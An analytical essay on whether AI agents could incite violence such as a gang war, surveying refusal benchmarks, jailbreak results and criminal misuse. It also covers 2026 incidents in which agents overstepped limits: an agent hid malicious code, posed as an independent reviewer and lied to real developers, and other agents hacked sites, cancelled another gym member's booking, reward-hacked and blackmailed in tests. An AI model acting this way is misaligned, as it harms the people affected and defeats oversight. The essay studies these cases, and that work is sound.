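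The researchers scored willingness and competence separately. Hand-written checks gave partial credit for steps such as using the right tools in the right order and emailing the right person. A second model checked all of the agent's messages for refusals, since an agent may start a job and then decline to finish it. Each task also had a harmless version, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which showed how well the agent did when it had no reason to refuse.

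The overall harm score is then roughly:

harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × score on the tasks not refused

This has the same form as the earlier equation for harm. The researchers ran the tasks as written, then ran them again with a chatbot jailbreak they had adapted.

| Model | Refused | Harm score | Refused, with jailbreak | Harm score, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 81% |
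| GPT-4o | 49% | 48% | 14% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 16% | 4% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 14% | 17% | 69% |

The jailbreak barely affected the models' skill. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse, it scored about 82% on both the harmful and the harmless tasks. This is good evidence that refusal training had changed only whether the model used its skill.

Some refusals were partial. After completing a first step, GPT-4o might write a respectful message where the task called for a derogatory one. An agent told to insult a gang could therefore send it a respectful message instead.

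The harness also affected harm scores. A short instruction to refuse harmful requests cut GPT-4o's score from 48% to 17%, but Mistral Large 2's only from 82% to 69%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that their tasks are fairly easy and measure only basic skills. Each task needed between two and eight tools, took place entirely on a computer and came from a single request. A high score shows that an agent would start a harmful job and complete a short version of it. The score is very weak evidence that the agent would continue a violent plan for weeks, or that the plan would work.

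### Where newer models stand

Refusals seem to have improved a lot since 2024, but the public figures are patchy. Wizwand's *Malicious behavior measurement on AgentHarm Harmful*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a harm rate of 11% and a refusal rate of zero for GPT-5 in March 2026, and a harm rate of 6% for a run whose harness included extra safety measures. In the first run, either GPT-5 attempted the tasks without doing most of the harmful parts, or the test did not count its refusals.

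Other recent models do much worse. In April 2026, according to Wizwand's *Safety on AgentHarm*, Nvidia's open model Nemotron scored 79% for harm when it answered directly. It still scored 55% when it reasoned first, which gives a model a chance to identify what a request is for.

*ASTRA* (2025) describes another test, HAICOSYSTEM, in which simulated users with bad intentions try to talk an agent into helping over several turns. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) combines AgentHarm with LPS-Bench, which has longer computer tasks, and SafeAgentBench, which has household tasks. It tests five fairly small models, a common choice because they are cheap to run. Nobody seems to have published AgentHarm scores for the best models of late 2026, so their refusal rate on such tasks is unknown.

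The test closest to starting a conflict concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put eight leading models in charge of states in scenarios written by experts. The models almost never chose to use a nuclear weapon, but they chose nuclear threats far more often. Adding sentences that urged a strike affected their choices less than changing the state they played, and many answers varied from run to run. These results suggest that a model may avoid violence but be fairly willing to make threats, which might be all that someone in a gang feud wanted from it.

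### Harmful plans made of innocent steps

A model can refuse a harmful plan most easily when one request reveals all of it, but agents often see only a part. For example, someone stealing a piano might ask an agent to hire a van, buy straps and find out when the neighbours will be out, and someone moving their own piano might reasonably ask for the same things.

Anthropic's cases show that this weakness is real. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods for military customers through supplier searches and requests for quotes that each looked mundane. Anthropic's answer is to look for patterns across a whole account and check who the user is, because no filter can reliably infer intentions from one message.

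A gang war would be harder to disguise in this way than a purchase. Reading local news looks innocent, but eventually someone has to send a provocation or ask for violence. A filter could still have trouble recognising the provocation. Young men from Chicago could not agree on whether a post was a threat or a rap lyric, and a filter would have less local context than they did.

### Models that nobody can switch off

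Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer then can't see what users do or ban them. Users can also train the model further, which can remove its refusals.

According to the Global Initiative, the makers of WormGPT and WolfGPT deliberately released them without the safeguards that lead other models to refuse harmful requests. It adds that researchers who tested the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025 got past its safeguards every time, and that later findings suggest only a slight improvement.

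A system that runs on local models can also keep working after an AI company bans the user who built it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system that could cover about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on local models and kept working.

A determined user therefore needs only one model that is both capable enough and willing. Anthropic found that the service behind the chikungunya application had begun using other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Such switching is a serious problem for tasks that only the best models can do. It may matter less for a gang war, because a weaker open model can already write the messages, and even the best model can't make a gang believe them.

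### What criminals have used agents for

In 2025, criminals mostly used AI for what they were already doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that they added it to existing routines instead of building new ones around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described North Korean job fraud, ransomware sold by someone with only basic coding skills, and a large extortion campaign run with Claude Code.

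By 2026, agents were doing far more of the work, at least in hacking. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI systems rather than for their technical skill. In most of the hacking operations in its September report, AI carried out or directed the attack.

| Case | What AI did | What people did |
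|---|---|---|
| Data theft by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group | Nearly all the work of taking login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set the goals and demanded ransoms |
| A network of more than 20 dating apps | Ran over 4,700 fake personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Made video calls and followed users on social media |
| Political articles for paying clients | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Decided which side each article should take |
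| A guided rocket in Yemen | Wrote and reviewed guidance software | Supplied the hardware and fired the rocket in a test that apparently failed |

In the hacking cases, people still chose the targets, turned the results into money and reviewed the agents' work. Anthropic warns against equating autonomy with harm, because in several of the most serious break-ins a person directed every step.

The dating apps are the most relevant to a gang war, because their business was winning the trust of strangers. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and nothing within a single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude occasionally recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. The owners still paid real people to appear on video, with about one human profile for every three AI ones. Even lonely people who had signed up to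 meet someone wanted proof that the other person existed, and gang members would probably want more.

Anthropic found that most of the propaganda campaigns' content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest reach came through established state media. One group tried to exploit existing trust by having an agent impersonate a real Iranian activist in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. This is more worrying than an anonymous account, although Anthropic does not report that it led any of the contacts to act.

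### Does any case involve organised violence?

Several cases involve preparations for war or help for violent states. A small Russian team used Claude to build software for attack drones that could choose human targets on their own. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In a case from China, Claude first refused to write a police report on suppressing dissent, then complied and helped single out ten private citizens for "control".

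The closest case to organised crime with physical coercion comes from Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT to write to victims of romance and investment scams. Its members also used it to record workers' debts and fines and to translate messages between staff, and some conversations appeared to refer to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular worker. ChatGPT seems to have been used for translation and clerical work in an organisation that people already ran.

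No case in these reports seems to involve a gang conflict or a hired attack. That is some evidence that such uses are rare, but how much depends on how many the companies would have noticed and published. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 30% chance of ending up in a report. If there had been 20 attempts, the chance of seeing none of them would be:

0.7^20 ≈ 0.1%

With only five attempts, the chance of seeing no reports would be about 17%. The lack of reports would therefore be strong evidence against frequent attempts but only weak evidence against a handful. The 30% is invented, and the real figure would be close to zero for anyone running an open model at home. The companies also publish only selected cases. Above all, the lack of reports can't show whether an agent would succeed, because few people may have tried.

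### When chatbot users turn violent

A series of lawsuits accuses ChatGPT of encouraging users toward violence. According to the headline of Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*, the chatbot has been accused of abetting ten homicides in under two years. These are accusations, and how much has been established varies greatly among the best-known cases.

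In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then himself. He had posted videos of his long exchanges with ChatGPT. His estate and his mother's have both sued OpenAI. According to Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*, his estate alleges that the chatbot assured him he wasn't crazy, agreed that people were trying to kill him, and told him that his mother's printer was a surveillance device. The estate argues that the killing would not have happened without ChatGPT, though its complaint also describes mental health problems that went back to 2018.

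As of early 2026, the full conversations were not public and the lawyers were still seeking those from the last days, according to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*. OpenAI called the deaths tragic and said it designs ChatGPT to calm distressed users and point them to real-world help.

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* summarises two other cases. In one, the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT discussed with the accused gunman what would bring a shooting national attention. In the other, a North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that he also claims ChatGPT first fuelled her delusions about him. Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for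 insufficient evidence.

A count of cases can't establish that chatbots cause violence, because chatbots have so many users that some would be violent anyway. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in 100,000 of them killed someone each year for unrelated reasons, it would have 5,000 killers among its users every year, and many of those killers would have asked it about their troubles. Transcripts are much better evidence because they can show whether a user already had a plan before the conversation and whether the chatbot argued against it or built on it.

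I think a chatbot could plausibly strengthen a delusion enough to contribute to a killing. The quotations in the Soelberg complaint are alarming even if his lawyers picked the worst ones. But his situation was very different from a gang member's. He sought out the chatbot himself, reportedly spent hours a day with it for months, and was increasingly isolated, whereas gang members have friends they can check a story with. Nothing in the complaints suggests that ChatGPT was trying to bring about a killing or that it chose the victim. An agent with a violent goal would have to find someone equally receptive and steer them toward a particular target.

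### Who would want a gang war?

Other criminals have the most obvious motive. A third gang might profit if two rivals fought each other. Its leaders would already know the feuds and the people involved, and could commission violence online themselves, so an agent would add little beyond translation and record-keeping.

A hostile government might want disorder in another country. It would have money and staff, and an agent could reduce the staff it needed. But governments that have used Claude for propaganda reached the most people through their own broadcasters, which would not help much in provoking one particular gang.

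That leaves people who want revenge, attention or chaos, like the owner of ChaosGPT. They have the most to gain from an agent because they start with so little. An agent could read every local news story and write hundreds of messages for them, but they would still lack credibility and local knowledge.

Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for the extra harm that AI lets someone do beyond what they could do without it. Suppose an agent raises a gang leader's chance of starting a war from 40% to 42%, and a stranger's from 0.1% to 0.3%. The stranger's chance triples, but the gang leader's rises by ten times as many percentage points. If more than ten strangers tried for every gang leader, the strangers would account for most of the added danger. These numbers are invented too, but they show why it matters how many people would try. Refusals probably do the most good by reducing that number. They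 won't stop a government or an established gang, but they may well put off someone who is angry for an evening and subscribes to only one chatbot.

Using a commercial agent also leaves a written record of the plan with a company that may read it and call the police. A gang leader who gives an order in person leaves no such record. Someone who runs an open model can avoid the company, but any messages the agent sends will still end up on other people's phones.

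## Do agents turn to harm that nobody asked for?

AI agents sometimes cause harm that nobody asked for, usually because it helps them with a task they were given. In July 2026 an agent spent more than a day trying to trick software developers into accepting malicious code, although its instructions were only to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. There is much less evidence that agents choose harmful goals for themselves, which would be more alarming.

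### A hacking exercise that reached real people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet.

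| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. The other five models never did, but they averaged only about nine runs each, too few to rule out occasional misbehavior. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would still have a 39% chance of having no incidents in nine runs.

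In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project that it mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. The project's two maintainers had to approve the fix. To persuade them, the agent created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and emailed them both under invented names.

Another GitHub user warned publicly that the fix contained malware. According to AISI's summary, reproduced in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent denied the accusation and used its second account to support the denial. It planned to post the second message a few minutes after the first "so it reads as independent feedback", and then thanked its own account for the "independent verification". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the agent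 replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. They found no resulting harm, but AISI thought several cases had come close to causing it, and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

This agent researched real people, invented identities and changed its story when challenged, all without being told to deceive anyone. An agent trying to start a gang war would need some of the same skills. But this one failed to persuade a maintainer to accept a small code change, even though maintainers often accept changes from strangers. Gang members would have much less reason to trust it.

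### What the agent knew

AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour, including the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI also had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet or that they should leave real people alone, because it had not previously been clear that a model with safety training needed such instructions.

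The agent's beliefs are less clear. At one point it reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it appears to have concluded that the two developers were characters in the exercise. If so, it attempted part of the harm by mistake. A person playing a hacker in a training exercise might also lie to a colleague playing the victim. But the agent had little reason to think the developers were taking part, and it kept going after a stranger objected in public.

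Other tests produced clearer mistakes. OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise by the testing company Irregular in which a made-up target shared its name with a real website. The test was mistakenly left connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. Anthropic disclosed three similar incidents. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic's latest model stopped attacking when it realised it was on the open internet, while an older one sometimes continued despite evidence that its targets were real. Newer models may therefore be better at stopping, although Mythos 5, which was also new, continued after realising that GitHub was real.

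AISI warns against drawing broad conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions, and says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs were also not fully independent. One Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents could use the account, and GPT-5.6 Sol later reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. One agent's misbehaviour can therefore make the next agent's easier, so 10 bad runs provide weaker evidence than 10 independent ones would.

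### Harm during ordinary tasks

AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But milder cases had already happened, and nobody had asked those agents to hack anything.

Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company, used Claude in the OpenClaw harness to book gym classes that filled up quickly. The agent found that the gym's software barely checked who was allowed to do what, which let it book classes long before booking opened. Later, Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place, which removed the person at the top of the list. Bird told it to undo this, but it couldn't.

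The harm was small, and the account comes from Bird himself. But his request was ordinary. He asked only *whether* he could move up, and a human assistant would probably have phoned the gym to find out.

An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026 was more personal. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code, and Shambaugh rejected it because the project wanted human contributors. The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later apologised. The agent's owner eventually came forward anonymously and denied asking for the post. However, the owner had given the agent a personality file with instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

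The owner's denial is hard to check. If it is true, a person made the agent combative, but the agent chose the victim. An attack on someone's reputation is closer to gang violence than a stolen gym place is, because gangs often fight over reputation. Shambaugh responded by writing about the episode, but a similar post about a gang member could lead to violence even if the agent had no interest in causing it.

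The best-known case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another public body, it retrieved public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics website. The site held no individual patients' records. OpenAI had noted the incident internally by 12 August, but didn't tell the agency responsible until 10 September.

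Some researchers doubt that this was a hack. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the site's code sent visitors to an entrance that required no password, so the agent may simply have followed directions. That would explain how it got in, but OpenAI said in an email to the agency that the model also found a way to make the server carry out instructions, that it read parts of internal program files, and that it created a small test file. The agency's security team also confirmed that the site had a vulnerability. The agent probably did more than read a badly configured website, though its activity logs would be better evidence than either side's statements.

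Other cases resembled the Medicare one. Martin reports that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found agents using real attack techniques against several other sites in May and June, including a university's digital library. Transluce linked the agents to OpenAI and concluded that they were doing "mundane data retrieval tasks". OpenAI responded that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

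Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a pattern across dozens of breaches in which people set the objective and the agents improvised ways to achieve it.

### Why agents look for a way round

Training can teach a model to do this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the example of an agent that had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser had far more control over the computer than it should have, and used that control to change the time directly. The post showed the right time, so the agent received its reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

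Nobody had meant to reward breaking into the system, but the task was faulty and the scoring depended only on the result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

Persistence makes the problem worse. In a discussion of a newer model, OpenAI acknowledged that the ability to keep working toward an objective through repeated attempts can also lead a model to find and exploit weaknesses in its environment. Suppose an agent that is stuck has a 1% chance each hour of trying something it shouldn't. The chance that it does so at least once is:

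1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 8% over a working day

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% over 100 hours

The 1% is invented, but the effect appears in OpenAI's data. The longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the July message board. As time horizons grow, agents could therefore cause more unrequested harm even if their behaviour in any given hour stayed the same.

OpenAI is now trying to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. This seems sensible, because an agent rewarded only for finishing has no good option when a task is impossible. But it is difficult to get right, and Live Science reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model had problems staying within the scope of a task and seeking permission.

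### Tests that tempt a model

Incidents show that a behaviour is possible, but controlled tests better show what triggers it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models control of the email at an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Nobody asked it to do anything about either. When the company's new direction also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

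The scenario was contrived so that the model had few other ways to prevent the replacement and was sure to find out about the affair. The 96% therefore doesn't indicate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. However, many of the models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and went ahead, so they had not simply misunderstood what they were doing. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55%) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (about 7%).

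Newer models do much better. Anthropic has reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward no longer blackmail anyone in this test. Part of the improvement may be specific to the test, which is now so famous that a model might recognise it. Mythos 5, which is newer than Haiku 4.5, still deceived real developers in a situation that looked nothing like an office inbox.

*PropensityBench*, which researchers at Scale AI and several universities published in November 2025, tests a wider range of temptations. Its nearly 6,000 scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems spreading copies of themselves. Each scenario works roughly like this:

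1. The agent gets a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool. The instructions forbid the harmful one.
2. The safe tool keeps failing.
3. Messages put more and more pressure on the agent, for example by bringing a deadline closer or threatening a loss of money.
4. The agent fails the scenario if it uses the harmful tool.

The tools are imitations that take no special skill to use, so the researchers can measure propensity without also measuring capability. The models used the harmful tool in about 19% of scenarios on average without pressure and about 47% under pressure. Rates under pressure ranged from about 11% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

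These models are old, and the test makes misbehaviour unusually easy because a real agent would have to think of the harmful method itself, as Mythos 5 did. But the effect of pressure fits the cases outside the laboratory, where agents usually misbehaved after an ordinary method had failed.

Agents' instructions can also bring them into conflict. In another test, instances of Claude given conflicting orders sabotaged one another. This didn't require hostility, since each could treat the others as obstacles to its own task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated readily, but they had similar tasks. Copies of the same model may therefore cooperate or fight depending on what people ask them to do. Two rival businesses that each ran a persistent agent could end up in a dispute that neither owner had ordered.

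### The same model in a different set-up

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI found that attempts can drop more than 100-fold when a model runs in the set-up its customers get instead of the simple instructions and harness it uses for research models.

This is some of the best evidence that propensity depends on both the model and its setting. Saying that a model "tries to hack other companies" is incomplete without describing its instructions and tools, which can change how often it tries by a factor of 100. AgentHarm had shown a smaller effect of the same kind, when one short instruction cut GPT-4o's harm score by nearly two thirds.

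The technical report calls the result preliminary, and "can drop" doesn't specify how much attempts fall in a typical case. The ratio also doesn't show how common attempts remain. If a model made such an attempt in 20% of runs in the research set-up, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.2% in the customer set-up, or 2,000 attempts in a million runs of similar tasks. Most everyday tasks, though, would prompt far fewer such attempts than an impossible hacking test does.

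The protection also depends on people using the safer set-up. Bird and the owner of Rathbun both ran their agents in OpenClaw, where users can write many of the agent's instructions. Someone who wants an agent to be relentless can tell it to be, perhaps without realising how else the instruction will change its behaviour.

### What agents do without a task

If agents had harmful goals of their own, those goals might show up when the agents had nothing else to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each and told them they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each agent went through ten cycles, and its last message in one cycle became a note to itself in the next. It could save memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly answered questions.

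The 18 runs fell into three groups:

| What the agent mainly did | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a project and worked on it | 7 | An agent running on OpenAI's o3 designed a search algorithm based on ants |
| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | A Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | A Claude Opus agent explored being both "the experiment and the experimenter" |

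GPT-5 and o3 each produced projects in all three runs, while Claude Opus turned to philosophy in all three. Szeider thinks these tendencies probably reflect the models' training data and design rather than real self-awareness.

No pattern in the study involved planning harm, but this is only mildly reassuring. With no harmful runs out of 18, the true rate could be as high as about 15% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The agents also had no tools that could hurt anyone. The prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that spends ten cycles thinking about its own existence may partly be following that suggestion.

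The results agree with *Agents of Chaos*, where agents with email and a command line rarely pursued their own plans and usually asked a person what to do. Today's models are more persistent, but they have mostly shown that persistence after someone gave them a task.

In 2026 the company Emergence AI let agents live in simulated towns, and some of them committed crimes. This is weak evidence that agents want to commit crimes, because an agent can only commit crimes that someone has built into the simulation. If a tenth of the available actions were crimes, an agent that acted at random would commit about ten crimes per 100 actions.

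A simulated town also resembles a game or a story, and models have learned from many of both. Robbing a bank in a computer game shows little about how a person would behave in a real bank. Models can also notice that a situation is artificial, as Fable 5.2 did in the vending machine simulation. The towns could still help researchers compare models, since a model that steals much more than another in the same town probably differs from it in an important way. To learn whether the difference carries over to real life, researchers would need to test the same models with real email accounts and real people.

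### Tools, misaligned agents or company hype?

Experts disagree about what the incidents of 2026 mean. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell connects them to the old problem of "reward hacks", in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents dangerous tools. Willison was also unsurprised that agents with internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets.

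Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training, because agents from several companies have chosen unauthorised methods when these seemed useful. He points out that the companies still can't prevent this, even with billions of dollars at stake. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that AI systems have been cheating on tests for years, but argues that describing the attack as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

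A third group suspects that OpenAI was seeking publicity when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". One expert quoted by the science news site Scimex noted that OpenAI was preparing for a possible trillion-dollar stock-market listing. A company may well benefit when people believe its models are frighteningly capable.

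Hype could explain how companies describe the incidents, but not the incidents themselves. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility for it. AISI is a government body that had to explain why its test had targeted members of the public. The Medicare case led to a government taskforce and a public rebuke of OpenAI by Australia's prime minister, which is publicity a company is unlikely to want.

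Mitchell and Hobbhahn, who hold the other two positions, can agree that an agent was pursuing a goal people gave it, using methods those people did not want. They disagree about how much of the problem better instructions, permissions and test design would fix. Changing the set-up produced the 100-fold drop, which supports Mitchell's emphasis on human choices. But "you ask it to hack, and it hacks" doesn't fit the gym or Medicare cases, where people had asked for a booking and some statistics. If agents use unwanted methods during ordinary work, people can't prevent it just by avoiding dangerous requests, so Hobbhahn seems right that the tendency itself needs fixing.

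Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the common failure in the tests was that nobody was monitoring them properly. He doubts that the Medicare case was a hack in the normal sense, but he still wants a system that holds people accountable for what their agents do. Such a system would apply whether an agent is only a tool or something more.

### Has an agent come up with a dramatic goal?

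None of these cases shows an agent coming up with a dramatic goal by itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with a test they couldn't pass, and the agent that spent someone else's test tokens was trying to finish an assignment. ChaosGPT's owner gave it the goal of destroying humanity. When agents had no task, they designed algorithms and wrote philosophy.

Rathbun's blog post may be the closest thing to an exception. Insulting a maintainer would usually make the code less likely to be accepted, so the post looks more like retaliation, a small goal that nobody is known to have set. But rejected programmers often complain about gatekeepers online, and a model with a combative personality file could easily have imitated them. Retaliating against a maintainer is also very different from wanting a war between other people.

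The lack of a clear case is only moderate evidence that none has occurred. OpenAI's review of past behaviour covers billions of training and evaluation runs, and the worst incidents it has disclosed grew out of assigned tasks. But reviewers can miss behaviour they don't know how to look for, and early signs such as a search for passwords might be the same whether an agent has an unusual goal or a faulty task.

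An agent is more likely to stir up violence as a side effect of an ordinary goal. Suppose somebody tells an agent to get as many views as possible for a channel that covers local rap feuds. Insults bring views, and a reply from the other side brings more. By counting views, the agent could learn within hours which posts made people angriest, without needing to know whether anyone had been hurt. It would therefore avoid one of the main obstacles to deliberately starting a gang war, which is that an agent can't tell whether its plan is working. Most such feuds would still stay online, as they did among the young men Stuart followed, and there is no known case of an agent turning one into a shooting.
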